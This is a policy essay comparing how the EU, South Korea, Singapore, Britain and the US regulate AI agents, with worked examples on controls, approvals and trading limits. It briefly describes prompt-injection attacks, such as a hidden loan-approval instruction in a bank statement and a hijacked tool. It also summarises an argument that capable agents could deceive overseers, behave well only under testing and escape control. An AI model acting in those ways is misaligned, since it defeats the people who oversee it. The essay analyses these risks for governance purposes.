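The provider must also make human oversight possible. The bank's staff must be able to understand the agent's limits, spot unexpected behaviour, override its decisions and stop it safely. They should also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Oversight has to match the agent's autonomy as well as its risk, but the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. One exception is biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU data protection law separately restricts important decisions that software makes alone.

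The provider must state how accurate the agent is and make it resilient to errors, including those that arise from its interactions with other systems. The provider must also protect the agent against attacks, such as a loan applicant hiding an instruction to approve the loan in a bank statement.

Before selling the agent, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets all these requirements. In seven of the eight listed areas, the provider does this assessment itself. An outside body must assess biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied official standards, as well as products whose own safety laws require it. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The system needs a new assessment if a later change affects its compliance or purpose in a way the original assessment didn't foresee.

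As the operator, the bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with enough training and authority. It must also monitor the agent, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, report serious incidents and tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system. Because the agent scores credit, the bank must assess the agent's likely effects on fundamental rights before using it. Public bodies have the same duty for most listed uses.

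An operator also legally becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a bank that used a general office agent to score borrowers would take on all the provider's duties.

For a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the 3% ceiling is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000. The maximum for giving authorities misleading information is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. When setting a fine, authorities must consider whether the company cooperated, whether it reported the problem itself and whether it acted deliberately. National rules may also provide for warnings. Responsive regulation therefore still has a place in how officials enforce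 these risk-based duties.

### How the Act applies to agents

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the position that the existing definitions are enough. An agent will usually count as an AI system and contain a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether the Commission finds that it poses systemic risk. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities are particularly relevant to agents, and providers may have to build in safeguards to comply. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

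An agent's tier depends mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This test is harder to apply to the many agents that can do almost anything on a computer than to a product with one job. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service doesn't exclude it if the advertising promotes that use.

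Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls this "a very significant expansion" that could bring in chatbots and agents. Under the draft guidelines, according to another law firm, Arthur Cox, linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose count as a single system, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk tier by splitting the work between them. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the tier either, because the purpose stays the same.

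The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December.

### Classifying three agents

The same questions apply to any agent. Is the practice banned? Is the system part of a regulated product, or intended for a listed use? If it has a listed use, does an exemption apply? Does it interact with people or generate content?

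**A recruitment screener** reads CVs, looks up applicants' public profiles, ranks the applicants and emails rejections. The Act doesn't ban this, although a version that inferred emotions from applicants' faces in video interviews could fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work. The screener isn't part of a regulated product, but employment is one of the Act's listed high-risk areas, and the Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

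The exemptions don't apply to the screener, even if a recruiter makes the final decision, because ranking people by their personal data is profiling. By contrast, a tool that only checks professional qualifications against an official register may be exempt, according to Hogan Lovells. Because the screener is high-risk, the employer must tell applicants that it is using such a system. If the agent also chats with applicants, they must know that they are talking to AI.

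**A personal shopping agent** compares products, fills a basket and pays with the user's card. It would break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities if, for example, it steered people with dementia into ruinous purchases. Otherwise it is probably not high-risk, because ordinary shopping is neither a regulated product nor a listed use. Transparency duties apply if it talks to its user or to a shop's staff.

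Nobody has the operator's duties when a person uses the agent for their own shopping, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The agent could still move up a tier if its provider added a feature that assessed whether users could afford a loan, because that would be credit scoring. The draft guidelines might also make the whole product high-risk if the provider advertised it as an assistant for every part of life.

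The screener is in the high-risk tier and the shopping agent is not, even though only the shopping agent can spend someone's savings. The high-risk list is about health, safety and fundamental rights, and being shut out of work can do more lasting damage than a bad purchase. Consumer and payment law also protect the shopper. The tier reflects how serious the use is under the Act, not how much damage the agent's permissions would allow.

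**A coding agent** reads a company's files, edits programs, runs tests and releases new software. The Act probably imposes few duties for such an agent, because software development isn't a listed use and developers generally know that they are using AI. IMDA's four configurations of a software agent, from one that lists files to one that deploys code on its own, would all start in the same tier, which is partly why critics doubt that tiers suit agents.

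The operator can change whether the agent is high-risk by changing what it is used for. A power company that adapted the agent to run safety controls on the electricity grid would be using it in critical infrastructure, and could take on the provider's duties. An employer that used the agent's records to rate its programmers would be using it in the employment area. Hogan Lovells reports that, under the draft guidelines, a tool that supports workers without pressing them to be more productive should not be high-risk if only the worker sees its output.

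Most of the law's requirements for a coding agent may therefore apply to the underlying model. If that model poses systemic risk, its provider must test it and reduce dangers such as its usefulness for cyberattacks. But the provider cannot tell from those tests whether a company has given the agent permission to delete its customer database.

### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the law's publication date as 24 July, nine days before the first duties were originally due.

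One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The Act's requirements are broad, and standards are supposed to turn them into something an engineer can test. A provider that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked European standards bodies to write them, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

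Companies have known since 2024 that a recruitment screener would need adequate accuracy and human oversight, but not exactly what would count as adequate. The August 2026 deadline was also postponed by 16 months, so companies that prepared for it spent money earlier than they needed to. Both problems weaken the argument that companies know their duties before they build.

The delay also widens an exemption for older systems. The high-risk duties cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date, although providers and operators of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore buy a screener in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties. Agents tend to change often, so the exemption may not last long, but that depends largely on whether replacing the underlying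 model counts as a significant change.

### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea's similar law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes special duties on "high-impact" AI in listed areas such as health care, energy, transport, hiring and loan screening. Companies must manage its risks, explain its results where technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep documents. They must also check whether their AI is high-impact, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm this, which should help a company unsure how to classify an unusual agent.

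A recruitment screener would probably be high-impact in South Korea too, while ordinary shopping and coding agents probably would not. But the Korean law has no list of banned practices like the EU's, and its penalties are much smaller, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (roughly €20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

South Korea also relies more on escalation. A company that neglects its duties for high-impact AI generally first faces an order to correct or stop the violation, then a fine if it disobeys. Lawmakers fixed the tiers in advance, but enforcement looks more like the lower half of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. For a large company, an order to stop running an agent would matter far more than the fine.

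## Leaving the choice to operators, under guidance and existing law

The EU and South Korea sort AI systems mainly by purpose, so a coding agent that only lists files starts in the same tier as one that releases software on its own. The company running the agent knows which kind it has. Supporters of a third view would therefore let that company choose the controls, give it official guidance on how to choose, and rely on existing law to hold it responsible for what the agent does. Singapore has published detailed guidance of this kind. British regulators have focused on explaining how existing law applies.

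### Why operators might choose well

Much of an agent's risk depends on details that only its operator knows. Suppose two teams at one company use the same coding agent, one to maintain an internal help page and the other to maintain the software that takes customers' payments. A bad edit to the help page wastes ten minutes, but a bad edit to the payment software could stop the company's income. Any single legal rule for coding agents would be too strict for the first team or too lax for the second. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, leaves this choice to the users of its coding agent, CodeBuddy. According to IMDA, they can allow routine edits on a prototype without approval and require stricter approvals for a project with access to passwords or live systems.

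This approach can also adapt quickly. IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June. European standards bodies took over three years to produce the first technical standard for high-risk AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because guidance is easier to revise when it is voluntary.

The third argument is about incentives, and an example with invented numbers helps show when it holds. A phone company's AI agent adjusts customers' bills and sometimes overcharges them. The company can have staff approve none of the adjustments, only those above £50, or all of them.

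| Staff approve | Staff cost per year | Customers' expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | £0 | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| **Adjustments above £50** | £30,000 | £40,000 | £70,000 |
| **Every adjustment** | £150,000 | £20,000 | £170,000 |

If the law makes the company repay every loss, the company will choose the £50 rule, which is also best for the company and its customers taken together. A regulator that required approval for every adjustment would waste £100,000 a year.

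But suppose the company repays only a share *s* of the losses. Having no approvals then costs it £200,000*s*, and the £50 rule costs it £30,000 + £40,000*s*. Having no approvals is cheaper whenever *s* is below 30,000/160,000, or about 19%. The share could easily be that low if most customers don't notice a £6 error or don't think it worth a complaint. It could also be low if the losses exceed the company's assets. So the case for trusting operators depends on how much of the harm the law makes them pay for in practice.

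### What Singapore tells operators to consider

IMDA advises operators to first consider whether the job needs an agent, since ordinary software that follows fixed steps is sometimes the better choice. If the job does need one, the operator should estimate how likely the agent is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be.

| What affects the severity of harm | What affects its likelihood |
|---|---|
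| How much error the task can tolerate, and how many business processes depend on it | How far the agent decides its own steps |
| Whether the agent can see sensitive data, especially if it can store that data between sessions | How many steps the task has, and how much analysis each one needs |
| Whether it can reach outside systems, which might receive leaked data or too many requests | Whether it can reach outside systems, which might contain malicious instructions |
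| Whether it can change things or only read them, and how many actions it can take | Whether another company supplies or runs it, which limits what the operator can see |
| Whether anyone can reverse its actions | Whether several agents interact in ways that are hard to predict |

Access to outside systems is in both columns because a web connection gives attackers a way in and gives private data a way out.

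Under this method, unlike under the EU's tiers, an agent's risk changes when its permissions do. If an operator also lets a meeting scheduler email clients, the risk rises at once, because the agent can undo a calendar change but not a sent email.

IMDA leaves the operator to decide whether the risk that remains after all its precautions is tolerable. It does not weight the factors or set a score above which an agent is too dangerous to use. Two companies could therefore assess the same agent, reach opposite conclusions and both be following the guidance. The approach is meant to be flexible, but a company may accept a risk that the people its agent deals with would not.

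### Three tiers of IT request at Dayos

The IT agent at Dayos shows how an operator can turn these factors into working rules. Dayos sells an automation platform called Hero, and took 45 days to replace its own IT request system with Hero. The company scored requests on severity, reversibility and ease of review, and used the scores to sort them into three tiers.

| Tier | Share of requests | Severity and reversibility | Example | What happens |
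|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password reset | The agent proposes a solution, and the person who asked confirms it or objects |
| **2** | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Failed connection between two systems | The agent checks the logs, identifies the probable cause and writes up a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| **3** | 10% | High severity, hard to reverse | Security change | People do the work |

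Engineers deal with 400 of every 1,000 requests before anything happens, the ones where a mistake would be hardest to repair. Dayos plans to reconsider some of the third tier as safeguards improve.

The scheme is sensible, but parts of it look weak. Dayos puts requests for access in the first tier because it can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't take back files that somebody has already copied. The requester's confirmation also gives no protection if the requester is an impostor.

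The agent also judges how urgent and complex each request is, so it could mistake a security change for something routine. IMDA reports that the agent "does not touch" the third tier but doesn't explain what stops it. A misread request would do little harm if the agent's account lacks permission to make security changes, but if Dayos has only told the agent to leave them alone, the third tier is much less secure than IMDA's description suggests.

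The audits also have a weakness. A reviewer checks a sample of first-tier requests and reads the agent's own account of how it classified each one, but IMDA warns elsewhere in the framework that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

### Instructions, rules and structure

IMDA distinguishes technical controls by where they operate. Suppose an agent must never delete a customer's record. With a prompt-layer control, the operator writes "never delete records" in the agent's instructions. With a rule-based control, software between the agent and the database rejects every request to delete. With a structural control, the operator designs the system so that the agent can't delete records, for example by giving it a read-only account.

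The last two are system-level controls, which IMDA prefers for riskier actions. They are harder to bypass than instructions and apply to everyone in the same way. Instructions vary from one user to another, so a company that relies on them may end up with several versions of the same policy.

However, fixed rules work badly when nobody can define the harm precisely. Abusive language takes too many forms to list, so a second AI model that checks each message may catch more of it than a list of banned words. IMDA advises adding more monitoring or human review where operators have to rely on less predictable controls like this.

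Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, relies heavily on structural controls for the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent can use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent receives only reference numbers, never salaries or bank details, so no attacker can trick it into revealing that information. It could presumably still overpay one person if the total stayed under the maximum.

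### Where a person has to approve

Approval steps can also be instructions or system-level controls. If the agent is only instructed to ask for approval, it in effect decides whether it needs permission. The software that runs its tools can instead hold a request until it is approved, whatever the agent has concluded.

IMDA recommends the second arrangement for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls. IMDA also tells operators to try forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. If the person who approves requests is unreachable, the system should refuse them by default.

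Approvals are most useful for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Users can also set their own thresholds, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain price. Requests should be short and make the risk clear. For the most serious actions, the approver may have to write down a reason.

CodeBuddy's default settings show how an operator might limit how often people have to approve an agent's actions. The agent can read files without asking. It needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a command can be permanent for a project, which reduces repeated requests but means that a careless approval can remain in effect for months.

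IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who never objects may be approving proposals without checking them, or the agent may be right each time. Evidence from real use is a better guide than these measures to how well approval steps work.

### Judging an action by the steps before it

An ordinary permission covers each action separately, such as whether an agent may send email. Some actions are harmless alone but dangerous in combination, so operators can add a runtime policy check, which examines requests while the agent is working and can take into account what the agent has already done.

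Take a hypothetical insurer whose agent handles claims:

1. The agent opens a claimant's medical report. The checking software labels the session "sensitive".
2. It follows a web link that the claimant supplied. The software adds the label "untrusted", because the page could contain hidden instructions.
3. It asks to email a summary to an address outside the company. The insurer's rule is to hold any outgoing message from a session with both labels, so the email waits for a manager.

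If the agent had not opened the medical report, the same email would have gone straight out. The software only has to track two facts about the session, and doesn't have to determine whether the web page contained an attack or whether the attack worked.

The method has three drawbacks. A long session will tend to collect both labels, after which the software holds every outgoing email and staff look for ways to turn the software off. The labels also have to travel with the data, because if the agent passes its summary to a second agent whose session has no labels, the second agent can send it anywhere. Someone also has to identify each dangerous combination in advance. IMDA recommends mapping how untrusted data could move through a system, which should help with the last two problems.

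Some companies are already adding checks of this general type. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again when a previously approved command reappears with something suspicious added. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency. It is installing a runtime policy layer and will not allow the higher levels until the layer is in place. In the meantime, MSD by default confines agents that come with other companies' software to that software.

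### Starting small

IMDA advises operators to introduce agents gradually, because nobody can foresee every failure. They can start with experienced users, with a few trusted tools, or in systems where mistakes matter less.

In October 2025 GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave two coding agents to its own developers, who could use them only on less critical systems and without connections to external tools. It then built central logging, tried out a process for approving outside connections and ran mock attacks on its safeguards. The second phase, which was beginning when Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority described it, extends the agents to other government agencies and then to contractors.

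GovTech also loosened a control after finding that approving every command was tiring its developers. It let them run agents in a sandbox, where some commands no longer need approval, so a technical boundary replaced some of the human checks. A legislature would struggle to make that kind of adjustment halfway through a rollout.

Controls may also need tightening later. IMDA suggests a full review after a new underlying model or a change in autonomy, but only a light one after a small change to the instructions.

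### Britain's reliance on existing law

IMDA describes controls in detail, but there are no penalties for ignoring its advice. British regulators can impose penalties under existing law but have been less specific about the controls.

The DRCF's foresight paper of March 2026, which is not a statement of policy, divides AI services into five levels. A "tool" does one thing when asked, such as summarising a document. An "assistant" plans a few steps but leaves the person to carry them out. An "operator" (here meaning the software, not the company) completes a limited job once someone has authorised it, such as submitting an expense claim. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, but needs approval for important decisions. An "autonomous actor" manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

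In March, the DRCF considered the top two levels still largely theoretical, a view that already looks dated. By June, IMDA was describing a company, Stability Solutions, with 26 agents, some of which resolve network faults, running day and night across nearly all of its functions. The levels also combine an agent's autonomy with what it can do. A program that deletes files exactly as instructed has little autonomy, but it doesn't fit the definition of a "tool", which takes no outside actions. The levels therefore describe the market only roughly and are a poor basis for choosing controls.

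The DRCF was firmer on the law. All four members agreed that existing rules cover agents, and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for complying with them. The data-protection regulator, the ICO, requires traceable logs and meaningful human involvement. The Competition and Markets Authority enforces consumer law, which covers misleading claims, poor quality and unfair contract terms. Ofcom will consider the risks from agents where they fall under its rules on communications and online safety. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies its Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to support their customers' financial goals.

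The four regulators took the same position on 30 October in a joint statement about personal AI agents, which act for individuals rather than companies. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explains how existing law applies to these agents and how the regulators will work together as more people use them. Neely's *AI agents* (2026) reports that the ICO had already asked AI laboratories about their agent testing, and that its technology director had said autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

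### What the FCA expects

The FCA followed with more specific expectations on 24 November. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the regulator worries most about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments at speed.

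A bank and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent even if another company built it. They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. The FCA leaves the choice of controls to them. A bank could satisfy the FCA with a spending cap, an approval step or both, but would find it hard to excuse a lack of understanding by saying that the supplier had never explained how the agent worked.

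Banks must also prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank needs to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept payments on an agent's instructions, and who would be liable for a mistaken payment.

Technology companies may need the FCA's authorisation, whatever they call themselves. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that a product can become regulated as it gains features. For example, an app that only displays a user's accounts might later start recommending loans and then making payments. Its developer would have to reconsider its legal position at each step. The FCA says it will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation.

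The FCA also advises consumers directly that they can approve each transaction or let an agent act within limits they set beforehand, much the same options that IMDA gives companies. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the regulator has also outlined good and poor practice for firms and maintains that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA plans a "policy sprint" with companies and policymakers to work on what remains unclear.

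### Gaps in responsibility

All this assumes that existing law holds the company whose decisions caused the harm liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of the underlying models. If a bank pays for harm caused by a flaw in the model and can't recover the money from the developer, the developer has less reason to fix the flaw. The bank can add controls around the agent, but it can't retrain the model. The DRCF recognises a version of this as the "many hands problem", in which responsibility is split among so many companies that it is hard to say who should answer for the harm.

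The FCA may not think existing rules are enough. In July, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reported that the regulator wanted tougher rules for AI as agentic banking grew. Parliament decides which activities need authorisation, so the FCA cannot close every gap by publishing its expectations.

Companies that took part in the DRCF's discussions of agents said that data-protection rules take a lot of time to work through, and that start-ups and sole traders in particular need clearer guidance. MSD can send its most autonomous agents to a team of specialists, but a sole trader whose agent answers customers' emails has to do the specialists' work too, and may just accept the default settings.

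The argument that operators know best fits personal agents worst, because it was about organisations that know both the task and the system. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* points out that it matters whether the developer, the deployer or the user decides how autonomous an agent is. When someone uses a browser agent to shop, no bank or IT department has assessed it first. The user knows the task but probably very little about the system, and the provider, who knows the system, doesn't know the task.

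### An uneven response from developers

Personal agents have also given this approach an early test. On 16 November, the four regulators sent the Chancellor and three other ministers a joint letter (DRCF, 2026) describing their work on personal agents and what they expect of companies bringing these agents to market. The regulators want developers to approach them "early and openly". Some had done so, but overall "engagement has not been consistently early or open", according to a passage quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026).

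This complaint is mild, and it doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because Britain doesn't generally require developers to show an agent to regulators before launch. The letter is also about companies that develop personal agents, so it is little evidence of how carefully a hospital or a bank chooses controls for its own agent.

The British letter still counts against relying on guidance alone. The companies in IMDA's case studies volunteered to describe their precautions, and they are probably more careful than average. The letter covers a less select group, including companies that had good reasons to talk to regulators but didn't do so early or openly. For a personal agent, the developer also sets many of the controls that an employer would otherwise choose.

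Loosemore thinks the government has been slower than its regulators. To his knowledge, no senior figure has published a position on how agents should use public services on a citizen's behalf. He fears technology companies will settle the matter by launching their products first. Regulators can still enforce the law after a launch, but by then people may have given agents access to their bank accounts and email.

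## Requiring binding limits before an agent is deployed

Regulators who act after deployment can punish a company, but they often can't undo what its agent did. For example, nobody can recall patient records that an agent has emailed to a stranger. Supporters of the fourth view therefore want binding limits in place before an agent capable of serious harm is deployed, even if its operator has a spotless record.

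The simplest reason to require binding limits before deployment is that some damage is permanent. The threat of later punishment does not restore savings that people have already lost. Agents also act faster than officials, and a single agent can send thousands of requests in the time an inspector takes to read the first complaint.

The company may also be unable to pay for the damage. Suppose a start-up with £2 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing £100 million of harm. The expected harm is £1 million a year, but the start-up can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only £20,000 a year. If a control that removed the danger completely cost £100,000 a year, it would prevent ten times its cost in expected harm, but the start-up would save money by not buying it. A larger fine wouldn't change this, because the start-up couldn't pay it.

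Compulsory insurance is a milder option. An insurer covering the full £100 million would charge at least £1 million a year without the control and far less with it, so the start-up would install it. This works only if the insurer can estimate the 1% annual risk, which is hard for a new kind of agent.

### Agents too capable to test

In the most demanding version of this view, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" (*Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science*). These agents choose between plans by how far each would advance a goal over a long period.

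Some agents learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results during training. A capable enough agent might get more reward by taking control of whatever supplies it than by doing its job. People who could correct the agent or switch it off could prevent this, so it would have an incentive to deceive them. Cohen and colleagues think the same incentive arises for long-term planners in general, since most long-term goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere.

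Testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because an agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it is over. Testers could give the agent a real chance to escape control, but if it took the chance, the test would cause a disaster. Cohen and colleagues therefore want strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents, and mandatory reporting by developers.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies support one premise of this argument, warning that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. The claim that an agent would plan to escape human control goes much further, and a regulator would have to decide which agents count as "sufficiently capable". The argument also has little bearing on a shop's refund agent. But if it is right about the most capable agents, it undermines licensing as well as persuasion, because regulators usually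 base licences on tests.

### Permission before launch

Under prior authorisation, a company can't deploy an agent until a regulator approves it. The company describes the agent's job, lists its tools and permissions, and submits evidence that its limits work. The regulator can refuse, approve the agent outright, or approve it with conditions, such as a £500 cap on any payment. If the company later wants to add a tool or remove an approval step, it has to apply again. Some authorities already issue permits for driverless vehicles in much the same way.

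The main weakness is the regulator's capacity. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) identifies this weakness in an American proposal for mandatory tests before a model's release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models but could not block their release, and developers could release them if the center missed its deadline.

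Suppose companies submit 60 agents a year and a regulator can properly examine 20. If the law treats an agent as approved when the regulator hasn't responded by the deadline, 40 agents a year go into use unexamined. If the law treats it as refused until the regulator responds, the queue grows by 40 a year, and some of those agents would have done a lot of good. The regulator can avoid both problems only by hiring more staff or requiring authorisation for fewer agents.

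### A public register of agents

Registration requires less judgement from officials. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that courts rely on registers to establish who can be sued. A customer with a claim against a company can look up its legal address instead of tracking down its shareholders, but there is no equivalent register for agents.

Hadfield, a legal scholar who also co-wrote the *Science* article, illustrates the problem with a test devised by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In the test, an agent has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It might have to order stock, rent warehouse space and hire people. If it failed to pay a supplier, the supplier would need to know who was responsible.

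Under Hadfield's proposal, the law could tie each agent to a person or company that is responsible for it. Anyone doing business with the agent would have to check its registration, much as employers must check that a new hire may work in the country. The government could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules, and businesses would then have to stop dealing with it. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". She also thinks legislatures may eventually let agents own property and appear in court in their own names. Such agents would need assets or insurance to pay claims against them.

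This off-switch relies on the businesses an agent deals with, so it would do little about an agent that wrecks its own operator's files and never deals with anyone else. Criminals won't register their agents, and their victims may not check for registration. Revocation also comes after somebody has noticed the harm, so registration works best alongside limits that apply from the start.

Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a similar register for the most advanced AI models in 2023. Developers would confidentially tell the government each model's size, training data, testing methods and known risks, but wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Business customers would have to verify the registration, perhaps automatically each time they used the model, so suspending it could quickly halt their use of the model.

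### Legal limits on automated trading

Lawmakers can also require a particular limit without first inspecting every system. Stock markets have had such requirements for years because trading software can lose enormous sums before anyone understands what is happening.

Knight Capital, an American broker, used a program called a router to send customers' orders to the market. The US financial regulator, the SEC (2013), traced the firm's loss of control to two mistakes. In 2005, Knight moved some code, which broke an old function that it had left in the router but no longer meant to use. In late July 2012, it installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, some orders triggered the broken function, and the router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

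In 45 minutes, the router sent over 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight traded more than 397 million shares. It was left with a net $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and a net $3.15 billion of bets against 74 others, according to SEC figures quoted by Courthouse News. It eventually lost more than $460 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), this pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

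American law already required controls that should have stopped Knight Capital's faulty orders. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The checks must also catch likely errors, such as orders with an abnormal price or size and apparent duplicates. Seward & Kissel's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 million* explains that the rule aims to protect other traders and the financial system as well as the broker.

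The law requires the limits but lets the broker choose many of the numbers. A small broker can set a lower ceiling than an investment bank, and neither needs the SEC's approval for each new program. This avoids some of the rigidity that supporters of operators' judgement complain about.

Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. It also hadn't connected the account that received the trades to automated controls on the firm's total exposure. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

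Knight's huge loss is evidence against leaving the choice of controls to operators, because the firm had a strong financial reason to prevent the mistake and still didn't. The legal requirement wasn't enough either. The rule had existed for two years, but the SEC first enforced it after the disaster, with a $12 million penalty that was under 3% of what Knight had already lost. A binding limit has to exist in the software as well as in the law, and someone should test it before the system goes live.

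The EU also requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill function" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue (Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, applied since January 2018). If used quickly, this could have cut Knight's 45 minutes short, but it could not have reversed the trades that had already gone through.

A similar law for AI agents might require any agent able to move money to send its payments through a separate program with three limits: one on each payment, one on the total over a period, and a block on suspicious repeats. Suppose a refund agent gets stuck and refunds £40 every second. A £50 limit on each refund would let it pay out £144,000 in an hour, while an hourly limit of £2,000 would stop it after 50 refunds. Knight lacked an effective limit of the second kind, on the firm's total exposure.

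Trading suits this approach unusually well, however, because a stock order has a price and a size and reaches the exchange through a broker that can block it. An agent that reveals a client's secret does damage that software can't easily measure, and the agent may have dozens of ways to send the secret out. Legislators would probably have to start with actions that software can count or list, such as payments, deletions and changes to permissions.

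### The cyber agencies' advice

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by six agencies, recommends something close to this approach for agents generally. One of its scenarios illustrates the risk of excessive permissions. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's permissions. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

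The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and keep a register of trusted agents. Systems should refuse access to any agent that isn't on the register. Such a register is a private version of Hadfield's and covers only one organisation. Software should also check an agent's permissions each time it acts, since approval at start-up may be out of date an hour later.

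Like IMDA, the agencies advise introducing agents gradually. If an agent is unsure what to do, it should stop and refer the matter to a person. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies want human approval wherever a mistake could do serious harm, including before an agent resets a system, sends data outside the network or deletes critical records. They rank the ability to contain and reverse mistakes above efficiency.

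The guidance calls oversight and monitoring "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites", but it is only advice. A legislature could make parts of it binding. For instance, an inspector can test whether an agent can alter its own logs, but the agencies' call for "strong governance" would be much harder to enforce.

### Proposals in the US Congress

Members of Congress have proposed binding rules for the most advanced AI models, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a fourth bill that goes much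 further.

| Proposal | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **MONITOR Act** | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside scrutiny of developers |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Representative Lori Trahan has revised the original bill | No binding federal safety standards, though the government could still block dangerous models |
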